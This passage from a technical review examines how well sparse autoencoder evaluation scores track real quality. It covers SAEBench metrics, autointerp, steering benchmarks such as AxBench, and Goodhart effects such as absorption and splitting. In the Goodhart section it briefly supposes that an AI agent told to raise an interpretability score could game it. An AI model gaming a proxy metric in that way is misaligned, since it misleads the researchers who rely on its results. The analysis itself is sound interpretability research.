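Sparse probing does well here, but at k = 16 it cannot distinguish good SAEs from very good ones, because almost every SAE scores above 0.99 on single concepts while their true quality ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. The control is also less reassuring on two variants of the synthetic data, where its correlation with quality rises to about +0.7.

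TPP at its usual setting of 10 latents has no relation to quality, and it does better on the control than on the concepts it should measure. SCR looks reasonable with 10 latents but not with many. Even with 10, it scored a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On variants of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with quality among trained SAEs ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, though each correlation was computed from five SAEs.

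Both scores also failed on a real language model. Chanin tracked four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B over 1.5 billion training tokens. With 500 latents turned off, SCR and TPP fell as training went on, so barely trained SAEs scored higher than finished ones. For the two BatchTopK SAEs, SCR also fell with only 10 or 20 latents turned off.

If SCR with 500 latents falls as SAEs improve, a score that tracked quality perfectly would be negatively correlated with it. The correlation between autointerp and SCR or TPP, whether high, low or negative, is therefore only weak evidence about how well autointerp tracks quality. Chanin recommends dropping both tests, which may be slightly too strict for SCR with 20 latents or fewer, since it correlated positively with quality on the main synthetic data. Matryoshka's SCR lead in SAEBench, which uses 20 latents, is therefore still some evidence of quality, and its lead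 on absorption and RAVEL does not depend on either test.

Autointerp can't go through the same check, because synthetic activations have no text for an explainer to describe. RAVEL can't either, because it needs a language model whose answers it can change. The evidence that these two scores are valid is indirect, since they rise steadily as an SAE trains and are lower for an SAE with random weights. A valid score must pass both of those checks, but passing them doesn't show that it ranks two fully trained SAEs correctly.

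### How often the scores rank SAEs alike

Chanin also measured how far SAEBench's scores agree with one another. With four SAEs, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{4 \times 15}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an SAE's positions in the two rankings. A value of 0.4 means that the rankings disagree about two of the six possible pairs, and a value of 0 means that they disagree about three, the same as chance. Averaged over all pairs of reasonably informative scores, the correlation was +0.44 for four very different SAEs and +0.08 for four similar Matryoshka SAEs.

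Both numbers are averages, over 30 scores in one case and 17 in the other, so neither is autointerp's correlation with any particular score. Many of these scores come from the same test run with different settings, such as SCR with 5, 10 or 20 latents turned off. Even versions of one test can conflict. On the similar SAEs, scores on the original probing test with k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4.

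The +0.44 may also partly reflect sparsity. Two of the four very different SAEs had an L0 of 50 and the other two an L0 of 100. If two scores both ranked the L0 50 pair above the L0 100 pair and ordered the SAEs within each pair at random, their average rank correlation would be 0.8, although they would share no information about architecture. If they ranked the pairs in opposite orders, the average would be −0.8. With only four SAEs, the effects of L0 and architecture are hard to separate.

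Noise probably explains part of the drop to +0.08, since random errors pull a correlation towards zero. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of each score's variance that reflect real differences between SAEs, then roughly

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

On the similar SAEs, differences between variants accounted for 16% of the total variance in autointerp scores and 27% in *sae-probes* scores at k = 1. With those shares, even two scores with identical true rankings would have a correlation of only about √(0.16 × 0.27) ≈ 0.2 on single snapshots. Chanin describes averaging each SAE's snapshots first, which raises this limit. The +0.08 correlation is therefore compatible with some real agreement hidden by noise. But a developer tuning a design has the same noisy scores and can't expect one to confirm another.

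Chanin's repeated runs on two Gemma Scope SAEs allow a direct comparison. The last column shows how large a gap must be to stand out from reseed noise when each SAE has five runs:

| Score | Width 16,000 | Width 65,000 | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autointerp | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.006 |
| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.013 |
| *sae-probes*, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.001 |
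| SCR, 10 latents off | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.013 |
| TPP, 10 latents off | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.022 |

The wider SAE is ahead on autointerp and RAVEL, behind on the original probing test and SCR, and level on *sae-probes*. The gap in TPP is within the noise. Choosing the wider SAE for its autointerp score would not help a user find a concept with a single latent. The two SAEs may also differ in L0, so width may not be the cause of these differences, but a user choosing between them faces the same conflict between metrics either way.

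Comparing SAEs with the same architecture and width, and nearly the same L0, avoids most of these problems. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) took trained SAEs from SAEBench and trained them for another 15 million tokens, with the added goal of changing the language model's predictions as little as possible when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. Reconstruction improved by that measure for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, but RAVEL scores rose for ReLU and fell for TopK. In ReLU SAEs, probing scores also rose and SCR fell. In TopK SAEs, SCR and TPP rose and unlearning fell, though the TopK changes, including the one in RAVEL, were smaller and less consistent.

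## Whether the score predicts steering

Descriptions seem to matter most when SAEs are used for steering. Someone who wants a model to talk about bridges searches the descriptions, finds a latent labelled "mentions of bridges" and turns it up. If the autointerp score predicted how well this works, using it in place of steering tests would save a lot of computing. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Xu Wang and three colleagues needed 15 to 23 hours to test one SAE for steering, but 8 to 12 minutes to calculate its autointerp score.

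### How steering works and how AxBench grades it

To steer with latent $f$, the user adds its decoder direction $v_f$ to the activation vector while the model writes:

$$x_{\text{steer}} = x + \alpha\, m_f\, v_f$$

Here $m_f$ is the latent's largest known activation and $\alpha$ is the steering factor. The "red triangle" latent from the toy SAE has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5, so a factor of 0.4 adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and moves the vector from (3, 4) to (4.2, 5.6). The text doesn't change if the factor is too small, and the model repeats a word or two endlessly if it is too large.

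The usual test comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). For each concept, the steered model answers ten everyday instructions, and a language model rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: whether the concept appears (C), whether the answer fits the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

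Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5. A single zero makes the whole score zero, so a fluent answer that never mentions bridges scores zero, and so does "bridge bridge bridge". Wu and colleagues try 14 steering factors, pick the one that scores best on five of the instructions, and report its score on the other five.

They took 500 concepts for each of four model layers from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, and ran competing methods on the same concepts. They also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in labelled text, as an AUC. The averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B were:

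| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask the model to bring in the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: fine-tune a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: train one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means between texts with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
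| SAE latent that best classifies the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing the latent by how well it classifies text, instead of by its description, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe uses the same direction to detect a concept and to steer toward it. It detects concepts about as well as the best method in the table but steers worse than the SAE latents. Detecting a concept and producing it are different abilities, and the autointerp score measures only detection.

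### Ninety SAEs

Wang and colleagues tested the link between the two scores directly. They trained SAEs of width 16,384 on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, at one layer near the middle of each. For each model they used five architectures (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) and six L0 levels from about 50 to about 820, for 90 SAEs in total. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE, then averaged the latents' autointerp scores to get the SAE's autointerp score and their AxBench scores to get its steering score.

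They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares SAEs two at a time. Take four made-up SAEs:

| SAE | Autointerp | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.12 |

There are six pairs. In five of them the SAE with the higher autointerp score also steers better, and only A and B break the pattern. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total:

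$$\tau = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

A tau of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The share of pairs that agree is $(1 + \tau)/2$, here 83%. (Wang and colleagues use a variant, $\tau_b$, that corrects for ties.)

Over all 90 SAEs tau was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Someone who always picked the SAE with the higher autointerp score would therefore pick the better steerer about 65% of the time, against 50% for a coin. But two thirds of the 4,005 pairs compare SAEs for different language models, which is a choice that nobody faces. The results by group are more useful:

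| Group | SAEs | Tau | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 18 | 0.32 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
| Gated | 18 | −0.20 | −0.55 to 0.19 |
| JumpReLU | 18 | 0.42 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| ReLU | 18 | 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.65 |
| TopK | 18 | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.70 |
| L0 ≈ 50 | 15 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| L0 ≈ 80 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 |
| L0 ≈ 160 | 15 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
| L0 ≈ 320 | 15 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
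| L0 ≈ 520 | 15 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 |
| L0 ≈ 820 | 15 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 0.22 | −0.06 to 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 30 | 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.53 |

Tau is positive for four of the five architectures. It is negative for Gated SAEs, but with 18 SAEs the interval easily includes zero. The architecture rows mix all six L0 levels, so a positive tau could mean only that L0 moves both scores in the same direction.

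The rows that hold L0 roughly fixed are closer to what a developer needs, and they show a weaker link between the score and steering. Tau falls from 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 to around zero or below at L0 values above 500. It averages 0.165 over the six levels, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. At that average, the score and steering rank 58% of SAE pairs in the same order. With 15 SAEs, chance alone gives tau a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the overall decline is more believable than any single step in it. In the usual L0 range of 20 to 200, the three available values average 0.36.

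The way the test defines a firing may cause part of the decline. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the judge reads windows of 21 tokens. At an L0 of 820 and this SAE width, the average latent fires on 5% of tokens, or about once per window, which means many of the "random" windows must contain firings. At an L0 of 50, it fires about once in 16 windows. Differences in autointerp score between dense SAEs may therefore reflect how often their latents fire more than how clear the descriptions are.

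Even the matched rows don't isolate architecture. Each contains five SAEs from each of three models, so only 30 of its 105 pairs compare SAEs for the same model. The scores are also noisy. If latents vary here as they did in Chanin's tests, an autointerp score from 100 latents has a reseed noise of roughly 0.004 × √10 ≈ 0.013. Noise in either score pulls tau towards zero, so a tau of 0.165 could understate the real link.

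The group intervals in the October 2025 preprint give the range of tau that chance would produce, so they are centred on zero and don't show the uncertainty in the estimate. The version published at ICLR 2026 corrects this, and the table uses its intervals.

### Concepts from each SAE's own latents

AxBench tests every method on the same concepts, but Wang and colleagues test each SAE on the descriptions of its own 100 latents, so the lists differ. A BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-9B has to make the model write about gravitational lensing, and a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-2B has to make its model use the word "from". Some lists will be easier than others for reasons unrelated to the SAE.

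The two scores are also linked because they use the same descriptions. Suppose the explainer mislabels a latent for suspension bridges as "engineering terms". The judge then predicts its firings badly, which lowers the autointerp score. The concept rating may fall too, because the steered text is about suspension bridges rather than engineering in general. Such errors raise the correlation even if nothing is wrong with the latent. Vague descriptions weaken it. One published example, "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts", is useless for predicting where a latent fires but easy to satisfy in a steered answer.

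The test also doesn't measure whether an SAE has a latent for the concept the user wants. An SAE with no bridge latent isn't penalized, because the test never includes bridges. To find out whether the autointerp score helps someone choose an SAE for steering, researchers would have to write one list of concepts, find the latent in every SAE that best matches each concept, and steer with those latents.

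### What a latent fires on and what it makes the model write

The autointerp score does not depend on the decoder, as the SAE with the shuffled decoder showed, while steering depends on the decoder direction and how the model's later layers process it. In an ordinary SAE, each latent's encoder and decoder are trained together, but steering with a latent can still cause something different from what it responds to.

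Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two sides separately. They pass a latent's decoder direction through the model's final output step, a technique called the logit lens, and note the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. From this list they calculate two scores:

- The input score is the share of the latent's strongest firings that fall on one of the 20 tokens.
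- The output score comes from an experiment. The researchers amplify the latent with a steering factor of 10 while the model continues the phrase "In my experience,". They take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest and calculate $(1 - r/|V|)\,p$, where $p$ is its probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in this quantity over the unsteered model.

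One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It fires on the word "primary", so an explainer would almost certainly describe it correctly. Moderate steering with it has no visible effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if it were finishing the phrase "primary school". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it makes the model mention hair when it describes a girl in a crowd, but the latent does not fire mainly on words for hair, so a description based on its firings might well omit hair.

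The "primary" latent may show what often goes wrong. A latent that marks the current word influences the next word, which is usually different. Arad and colleagues found the same pattern among the few latents that score high on both measures. For example, steering with a latent for "contact" repeatedly produced "lenses".

High input and output scores seldom occur in the same latent, and they tend to occur in different layers. In the first half of the two Gemma-2 models, latents mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the reverse was true, and in between both scores were low. Wang and colleagues' Gemma SAEs are attached at layers 12 of 26 and 20 of 42, where few latents should strongly affect the output. That could help explain why their steering scores average only 0.13 to 0.17. But the SAEs in AxBench steered slightly worse at the later of the two layers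 in both models, so depth can't fully explain the low scores.

Discarding latents with low output scores improves steering. On AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, Arad and colleagues raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 by keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. The gain over their own unfiltered runs is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. They suspect that their unfiltered scores were higher than AxBench's because of different instructions or an unstable judge. The filter also drops concepts whose latents fail it, while the LoRA and prompting scores in their comparison cover every concept, including the hard ones.

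If descriptions are to guide steering, they should say what a latent does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) argues for this and proposes two ways of writing such descriptions. They often come out as more abstract versions of the usual ones, and combining both kinds did best at predicting inputs as well as outputs. Others have built tests to match:

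- In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the researchers add a latent's direction to the model's activations and have a language model explain the effect. They tune the strength separately for each latent, so that every intervention changes the model's predictions by the same amount.
- *SAEExplainer* (2026) scores every description twice. For the input score, a language model writes examples from the description, and the researchers check whether the latent fires on them. For the output score, the judge answers a multiple-choice question about text from the steered model, which tests whether the description captures the latent's effect.

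Arad and colleagues cite the Paulo study as finding a weak negative correlation between how well a description predicts when a latent fires and how strong a causal role the latent plays.

### Does the link vanish among the latents that steer best?

Most latents steer badly, so the weak correlation over 100 random latents might hide a stronger one among the latents that someone would really use. Wang and colleagues tested this with a selection rule of their own, the change in token confidence. They amplify a latent tenfold while the model continues "From my experience," and compare the probability of its likeliest next token before and after:

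$$\Delta C = -\ln p_{\text{after}} + \ln p_{\text{before}}$$

If the top probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the change is −1.1, and the latent has made the model more certain. A large positive value means the model has become less certain. Latents with values near zero hardly affect the prediction. Wang and colleagues took the latents with the most extreme values in either direction, formed sets of different sizes, ran AxBench on each set and kept the best set for each SAE.

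The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Selecting by output score gave 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255, respectively. The abstract reports a 52.52% advantage over the output score, but these averages imply about 30%. The 52.52% figure is the gap between the two methods as a percentage of the unselected score.

In both versions of the abstract, Wang and colleagues report that the correlation between autointerp score and steering "vanishes" after selection. The preprint bases this on a tau of −0.069, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. But that tau relates the autointerp score to the percentage gain from selection, not to the steering score after selection. If selection had exactly doubled every SAE's steering score, every gain would be 100% and the autointerp score could not correlate with it, yet the ranking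 of the SAEs and the original tau of 0.298 would be unchanged. An SAE that steers better can also have a smaller gain. Suppose selection raises the steering score of an SAE with a high autointerp score from 0.20 to 0.40, and that of an SAE with a low one from 0.10 to 0.30. The first SAE steers better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100% against 200%. The preprint's result therefore shows only that SAEs with high autointerp scores do not gain a larger percentage from selection.

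The published version fixes this by using the steering score after selection. Tau is then 0.082 (interval −0.06 to 0.22, p = 0.26), so about 54% of pairs agree. This is evidence that the link weakens, since the drop from 0.298 to 0.082 would be about twice its standard error if the two estimates were independent. It does not show that the link is exactly zero, because the interval still includes values close to 0.165, the unselected matched-sparsity average. The negative values in some groups, such as −0.19 for BatchTopK, are all compatible with chance. For TopK SAEs, tau rose to 0.47 after selection.

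Two features of the method also push the result towards zero. First, the selected sets are small, sometimes a single latent, so keeping the best of several favours lucky results, which no autointerp score could predict. Second, the autointerp score is still averaged over all 100 latents, although the steering score now comes from a handful of them.

A more direct test in the published appendix avoids the second problem. Wang and colleagues steered with only the 10% of latents that had the highest autointerp scores. Compared with using all latents, the average steering score fell by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and by 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but rose by 10% on Qwen. On two of the three models, then, picking latents by autointerp score was worse than picking them at random. This is likely because the easiest latents to describe fire on one particular word, and such latents make poor topics for an answer. Wang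 and colleagues still expect descriptions to be useful for filtering data, generating targeted data and steering towards particular concepts. They limit their conclusion to the use of the score for choosing SAEs.

### Can SAEs steer well at all?

Many people read AxBench as showing that SAEs are hopeless at steering, and if they are, a score that predicted steering would be of little use. Wu and colleagues attributed the poor results partly to the feature descriptions, because Neuronpedia's pipeline favours single tokens over broader ideas.

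Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up that suspicion by replacing the language model's descriptions with human-written labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, each tagged by its author with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that fire often in posts with a given tag and rarely elsewhere. They kept the 50 best matches per forum, using only tags with at least 50 posts and latents that passed a low output-score threshold. On Gemma-2-9B, steering with these latents came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums but remained below prompting.

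This win is less like-for-like than it sounds, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, while the SAE latents had simple tags, and prompting also improved with the simpler labels. The 50 matches are also the best of a very large number of candidates. But Jørgensen and Hansen found that their selected latents steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia descriptions, so easier labels can't explain the whole result.

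Jørgensen and Hansen's most interesting result for the autointerp score is that removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. The remaining measure used firing alone and still found latents that steer. This is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that input activations have little predictive power, but the two measures of firing are quite different. Arad and colleagues count matches between single tokens, and the "primary" latent would do very well on that. Jørgensen and Hansen require a latent to fire throughout posts on a topic and stay quiet in others, which a latent for one common word would usually fail to do. Evidence about inputs may therefore be more useful for steering when it concerns topics, but the autointerp score gives a perfect score to single-word and topic latents alike.

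Steering with more latents doesn't necessarily work better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares several ways of ranking latents for a task by steering with the top k latents together. Results didn't improve steadily with k for any of the rankings, because lower-ranked latents had little effect or a harmful one.

Jørgensen and Hansen also report that SAEs with low and high L0 steer about equally well, and present this as a contrast with Wang and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because Wang and colleagues found that the autointerp score predicts steering better among SAEs with a low L0, which can be true even if those SAEs steer no better. A developer who wants to steer can use an SAE with low or high L0, but has less reason to trust the autointerp score when L0 is high.

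## How the score can rise without better latents

The 90 SAEs in the steering study came from standard training recipes, and nobody had tuned them for a high autointerp score. The link between the score and steering could weaken further once developers use the score to pick designs, or tell an AI agent to raise it. The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control.

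### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, speak of a Goodhart effect when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. For an SAE, the goal is latents that people can understand and use, and the autointerp score is one proxy. They distinguish four kinds:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so anyone who picks the highest proxy value also picks lucky noise.
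- Extremal: the proxy follows the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows.
- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that does not raise the goal. A teacher who drills test-taking skills raises the marks on two tests and weakens the link between them.
- Adversarial: another party with its own aims exploits the proxy. In a story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

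The regressional form of Goodhart's law affects every imperfect score, including autointerp scores. The causal form also applies, because several changes to an SAE raise its autointerp score without making any latent clearer. The adversarial form arises only when someone gains from a high score, such as a developer with a paper to publish or an AI agent with a target to meet.

The extremal kind is plausible but less certain. An SAE with an L0 of 1 and an enormous width would be a lookup table, and its latents would be very easy to describe. But the lowest L0 in the steering study was about 50, where the link between score and steering was strongest. The study did not cover the lower L0 values at which the link ought to break.

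A weak link between the score and usefulness may exist before anyone optimises for the score, so a researcher has to vary the optimisation pressure to show a Goodhart effect. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains agents on a proxy reward with pressure $\lambda$ increasing from 0 to 1 and records the true reward $f(\lambda)$. If the true reward peaks at $\lambda^*$ and then falls, the size of the effect is $f(1) - f(\lambda^*)$. For example, a peak of 0.8 and a final value of 0.5 would give −0.3. The equivalent for SAEs would be to plot steering or probing performance against the effort put into raising the autointerp score.

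### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good variants of a design and scores each once. With reseed noise of 0.004, the best of the 20 will score 0.0075 too high on average. The table shows how this overestimate grows. Its last column gives the chance that the best variant beats an equally good baseline, also scored once, by more than the 0.016 threshold for a single comparison.

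| Equally good candidates | Average bonus of the best one | Chance of beating the baseline by over 0.016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 0.0075 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 26% |

The bonus grows slowly, and at 20 candidates it is still less than half the threshold. Noise alone is unlikely to badly mislead a developer who tries a few dozen settings by hand. With a thousand candidates, however, one search in four would produce a "reliable" improvement from noise.

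Real candidates do differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If true scores vary between candidates with standard deviation $\tau$ around an average $\mu$, and noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best guess for the true score $G$ of a candidate with measured score $M$ is

$$E[G \mid M] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}(M - \mu)$$

When the true differences between SAEs are as large as the noise, half of the top scorer's lead is genuine. Among Chanin's four similar Matryoshka variants, real differences accounted for about 16% of the variance in autointerp scores, so only about a sixth of a lead on a single snapshot would be genuine. The top scorer is still the most likely to be the best, but its published score is too high, and a fresh evaluation will usually give a lower one.

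Developers can also select among metrics. If SAEBench's eight scores were independent, a new design no better than the baseline would beat it by a "significant" margin on at least one score 18% of the time, since $1 - 0.975^8 \approx 0.18$. Developers can select among training seeds too. For nine of the scores that Chanin tested on the similar variants, including single-latent probing and several versions of SCR and TPP, a different variant ranked first with each of the three training seeds.

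### How absorption and splitting arise

The score can also rise because the latents become easier to describe but less useful. The best-known examples are absorption and splitting, which both follow from the training loss. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) studies both.

Take a made-up model in which the direction $g$ stands for "bridge" and the direction $s$, at right angles to it, for "Golden Gate". Text about an ordinary bridge produces the activation vector $g$, and text about the Golden Gate Bridge produces $g + s$. One way to rebuild both is to have a latent for each direction:

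1. On ordinary bridges, the bridge latent fires at 1.
2. On the Golden Gate Bridge, both latents fire at 1. The reconstruction is exact, L0 is 2 and the L1 penalty is 2.

Absorption is cheaper. The second latent's decoder direction becomes $(g + s)/\sqrt{2}$, so that it writes "bridge" and "Golden Gate" together:

1. On ordinary bridges, nothing changes.
2. On the Golden Gate Bridge, the second latent fires at $\sqrt{2}$ and rebuilds $g + s$ by itself. L0 is 1 and the L1 penalty is 1.41.
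3. The bridge latent must now stay silent on the Golden Gate Bridge, or the reconstruction would contain "bridge" twice. Its encoder learns the weights $g - s$, which give 1 on an ordinary bridge and 0 on the Golden Gate.

The reconstruction is exact either way, so any pressure towards sparsity favours the second solution. The bridge latent still looks like a bridge latent, but it fails to activate on some bridges.

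Splitting leaves no general latent. Suppose every bridge in the text is either a suspension bridge, $g + s_1$, or an arch bridge, $g + s_2$, and the SAE can use only one latent per token. A single latent for both kinds leaves a squared error of at least 0.5. Two latents, one for each kind, leave no error, and only one fires per token. Training will therefore favor two latents if the SAE is wide enough. A search for "bridges" then returns two partial matches, and a probe limited to one latent misses half the cases.

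### What a missed case costs

The bridge latent's missed cases barely affect its autointerp score, because they can only appear among the ten random sequences, where the judge would wrongly predict that the latent fires.

Suppose a concept occurs in 2% of sequences and its latent misses 30% of them. A random sequence is then a missed case with probability 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, and the chance that at least one of ten is a missed case is

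$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^{10} \approx 6\%$$

On average the test contains 0.06 missed cases, each costing one answer in 14, so the expected loss is 0.06/14 ≈ 0.004. Other values give:

| Concept's share of sequences | Cases the latent misses | Chance that the test contains one | Expected loss in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 6% | 0.004 |
| 2% | 90% | 17% | 0.013 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 0.3% | 0.0002 |
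| 0.1% | 90% | 0.9% | 0.0006 |

Even if every latent in an SAE missed 30% of a fairly common concept, the SAE's score would drop by about a quarter of the threshold for a single comparison. Most concepts are rarer, and a latent could miss 90% of a concept found in one sequence per thousand with almost no drop in its score.

Meanwhile, the absorbing latent can score well because its description, "The Golden Gate Bridge", is very easy to apply. A perfect score is 0.16 above the typical average of 0.839, so replacing an average latent with one that scores perfectly offsets the losses of about 37 latents that each miss 30% of a 2% concept. Absorption can therefore raise an SAE's average score, and reducing absorption could lower it.

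### Measuring sensitivity

To find missed cases, a researcher needs text on which the latent should fire. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) uses a language model to write such text. The model receives 15 sequences on which the latent fired, the ten strongest and five sampled in proportion to activation, and writes ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. Some latents in the published examples have an obvious meaning but low sensitivity.

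The language model's prompt leaves out the latent's description. In early trials, including it made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. A description can therefore be good enough for a judge to recognise when the latent fires, but still be a poor guide for writing text that activates it.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, ask a similar question with paraphrases. If a latent fires on a text, how often does it still fire when the same meaning appears in other words? They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 at three widths, from 3,072 to 12,288, and three values of k, with three seeds for each combination. Latents that fire on at least half of the activation vectors almost always survived a paraphrase. Rare latents, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of them, often did not, and more slots made things worse:

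| k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

The third column suggests the cause. With k at 128, the SAE keeps the 128th strongest latent and drops the 129th, but the two are usually almost equally strong, so a small change in wording can swap them. One rare latent ranked 128th by a margin of 0.022, then fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

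Reconstruction error fell as k grew, so tuning k for reconstruction would have made the rare latents less dependable. Huang and colleagues did not compute autointerp scores, but those also tend to fall as L0 rises, so they would probably have agreed with the sensitivity of rare latents about k. The two measures would disagree about width. Autointerp scores rise with width, but the sensitivity of rare latents stayed between 0.570 and 0.589 on GPT-2, and fell from 0.672 to 0.647 on Gemma-2-9B when the width quadrupled.

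Low sensitivity is not always a fault, since a latent may respond to a particular wording that the paraphrase removes. Huang and colleagues raised sensitivity with an extra loss term, which pushes the latents that fire on a text to outrank their closest competing latents on its paraphrase. They tried 16 settings of this term on 148 pairs of texts, and the best raised rare-latent sensitivity by 12.3 points. On 1,712 pairs not used to choose the setting, the gain was 8.8 points. The gain from the best of 16 settings should be expected to shrink on new data, though the new texts were also harder for the unmodified SAE, which may explain some of the difference. The same term had no benefit on Gemma-2-9B.

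### Many latents, one description

Splitting can also give several latents the same description, which the score does not detect. If a wide SAE has dozens of latents for different sorts of plural noun, the explainer may describe every one as "plural nouns", and each description may pass the judge's test. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often this happens in 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents. Identifying one latent out of 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits, and the labels supply 6.65, which leaves about seven candidates on average.

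These figures overstate the problem for any single SAE, because the 722 latents come from two language models and many layers. The 101 "plural nouns" latents are spread over 18 layers, and latents for the same concept in different layers should have the same label. But the test still has a gap, because a random sequence rarely contains the cases that would distinguish a latent from the latents most similar to it.

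McCann's remedy is to test each latent's description against its neighbours, the latents that fire on the most similar text. The judge compares two texts, one on which only the described latent fires and one on which only a neighbour fires, and should rate the first as the better match for the description. A description that fits both equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours per latent and four pairs for each, this takes roughly 32 times as much compute as an ordinary detection score.

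McCann also argues that pressure from detection scores leads explainers to write generic descriptions that fit a whole family of latents. The argument rests on Goodhart's law, not on an experiment. In SAEBench, the explainer writes one description per latent and never receives the score, so it is not under this pressure.

### Changing the mix of latents

A developer can raise the average without improving a single latent, because the average depends on which latents are alive. Return to the made-up SAE whose 1,000 sampled latents include 437 with perfect scores and 563 at the floor of 0.714, for an average of 0.839. If a change in training kills half of the 563, the average becomes

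$$\frac{437 + 281.5 \times 0.714}{718.5} \approx 0.888$$

This gain of 0.049 is three times the threshold. Adding easy latents also raises the score. If an SAE grows by 10% and each new latent fires on a single word and scores 1, the average rises from 0.839 to 0.854.

These are causal Goodhart effects, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates with chatbots. If informative answers tend to be long, a model that grades answers may learn to reward length, and selecting for high grades then yields longer answers that are no more informative. Selecting for high interpretability scores could similarly yield narrower latents that are no better.

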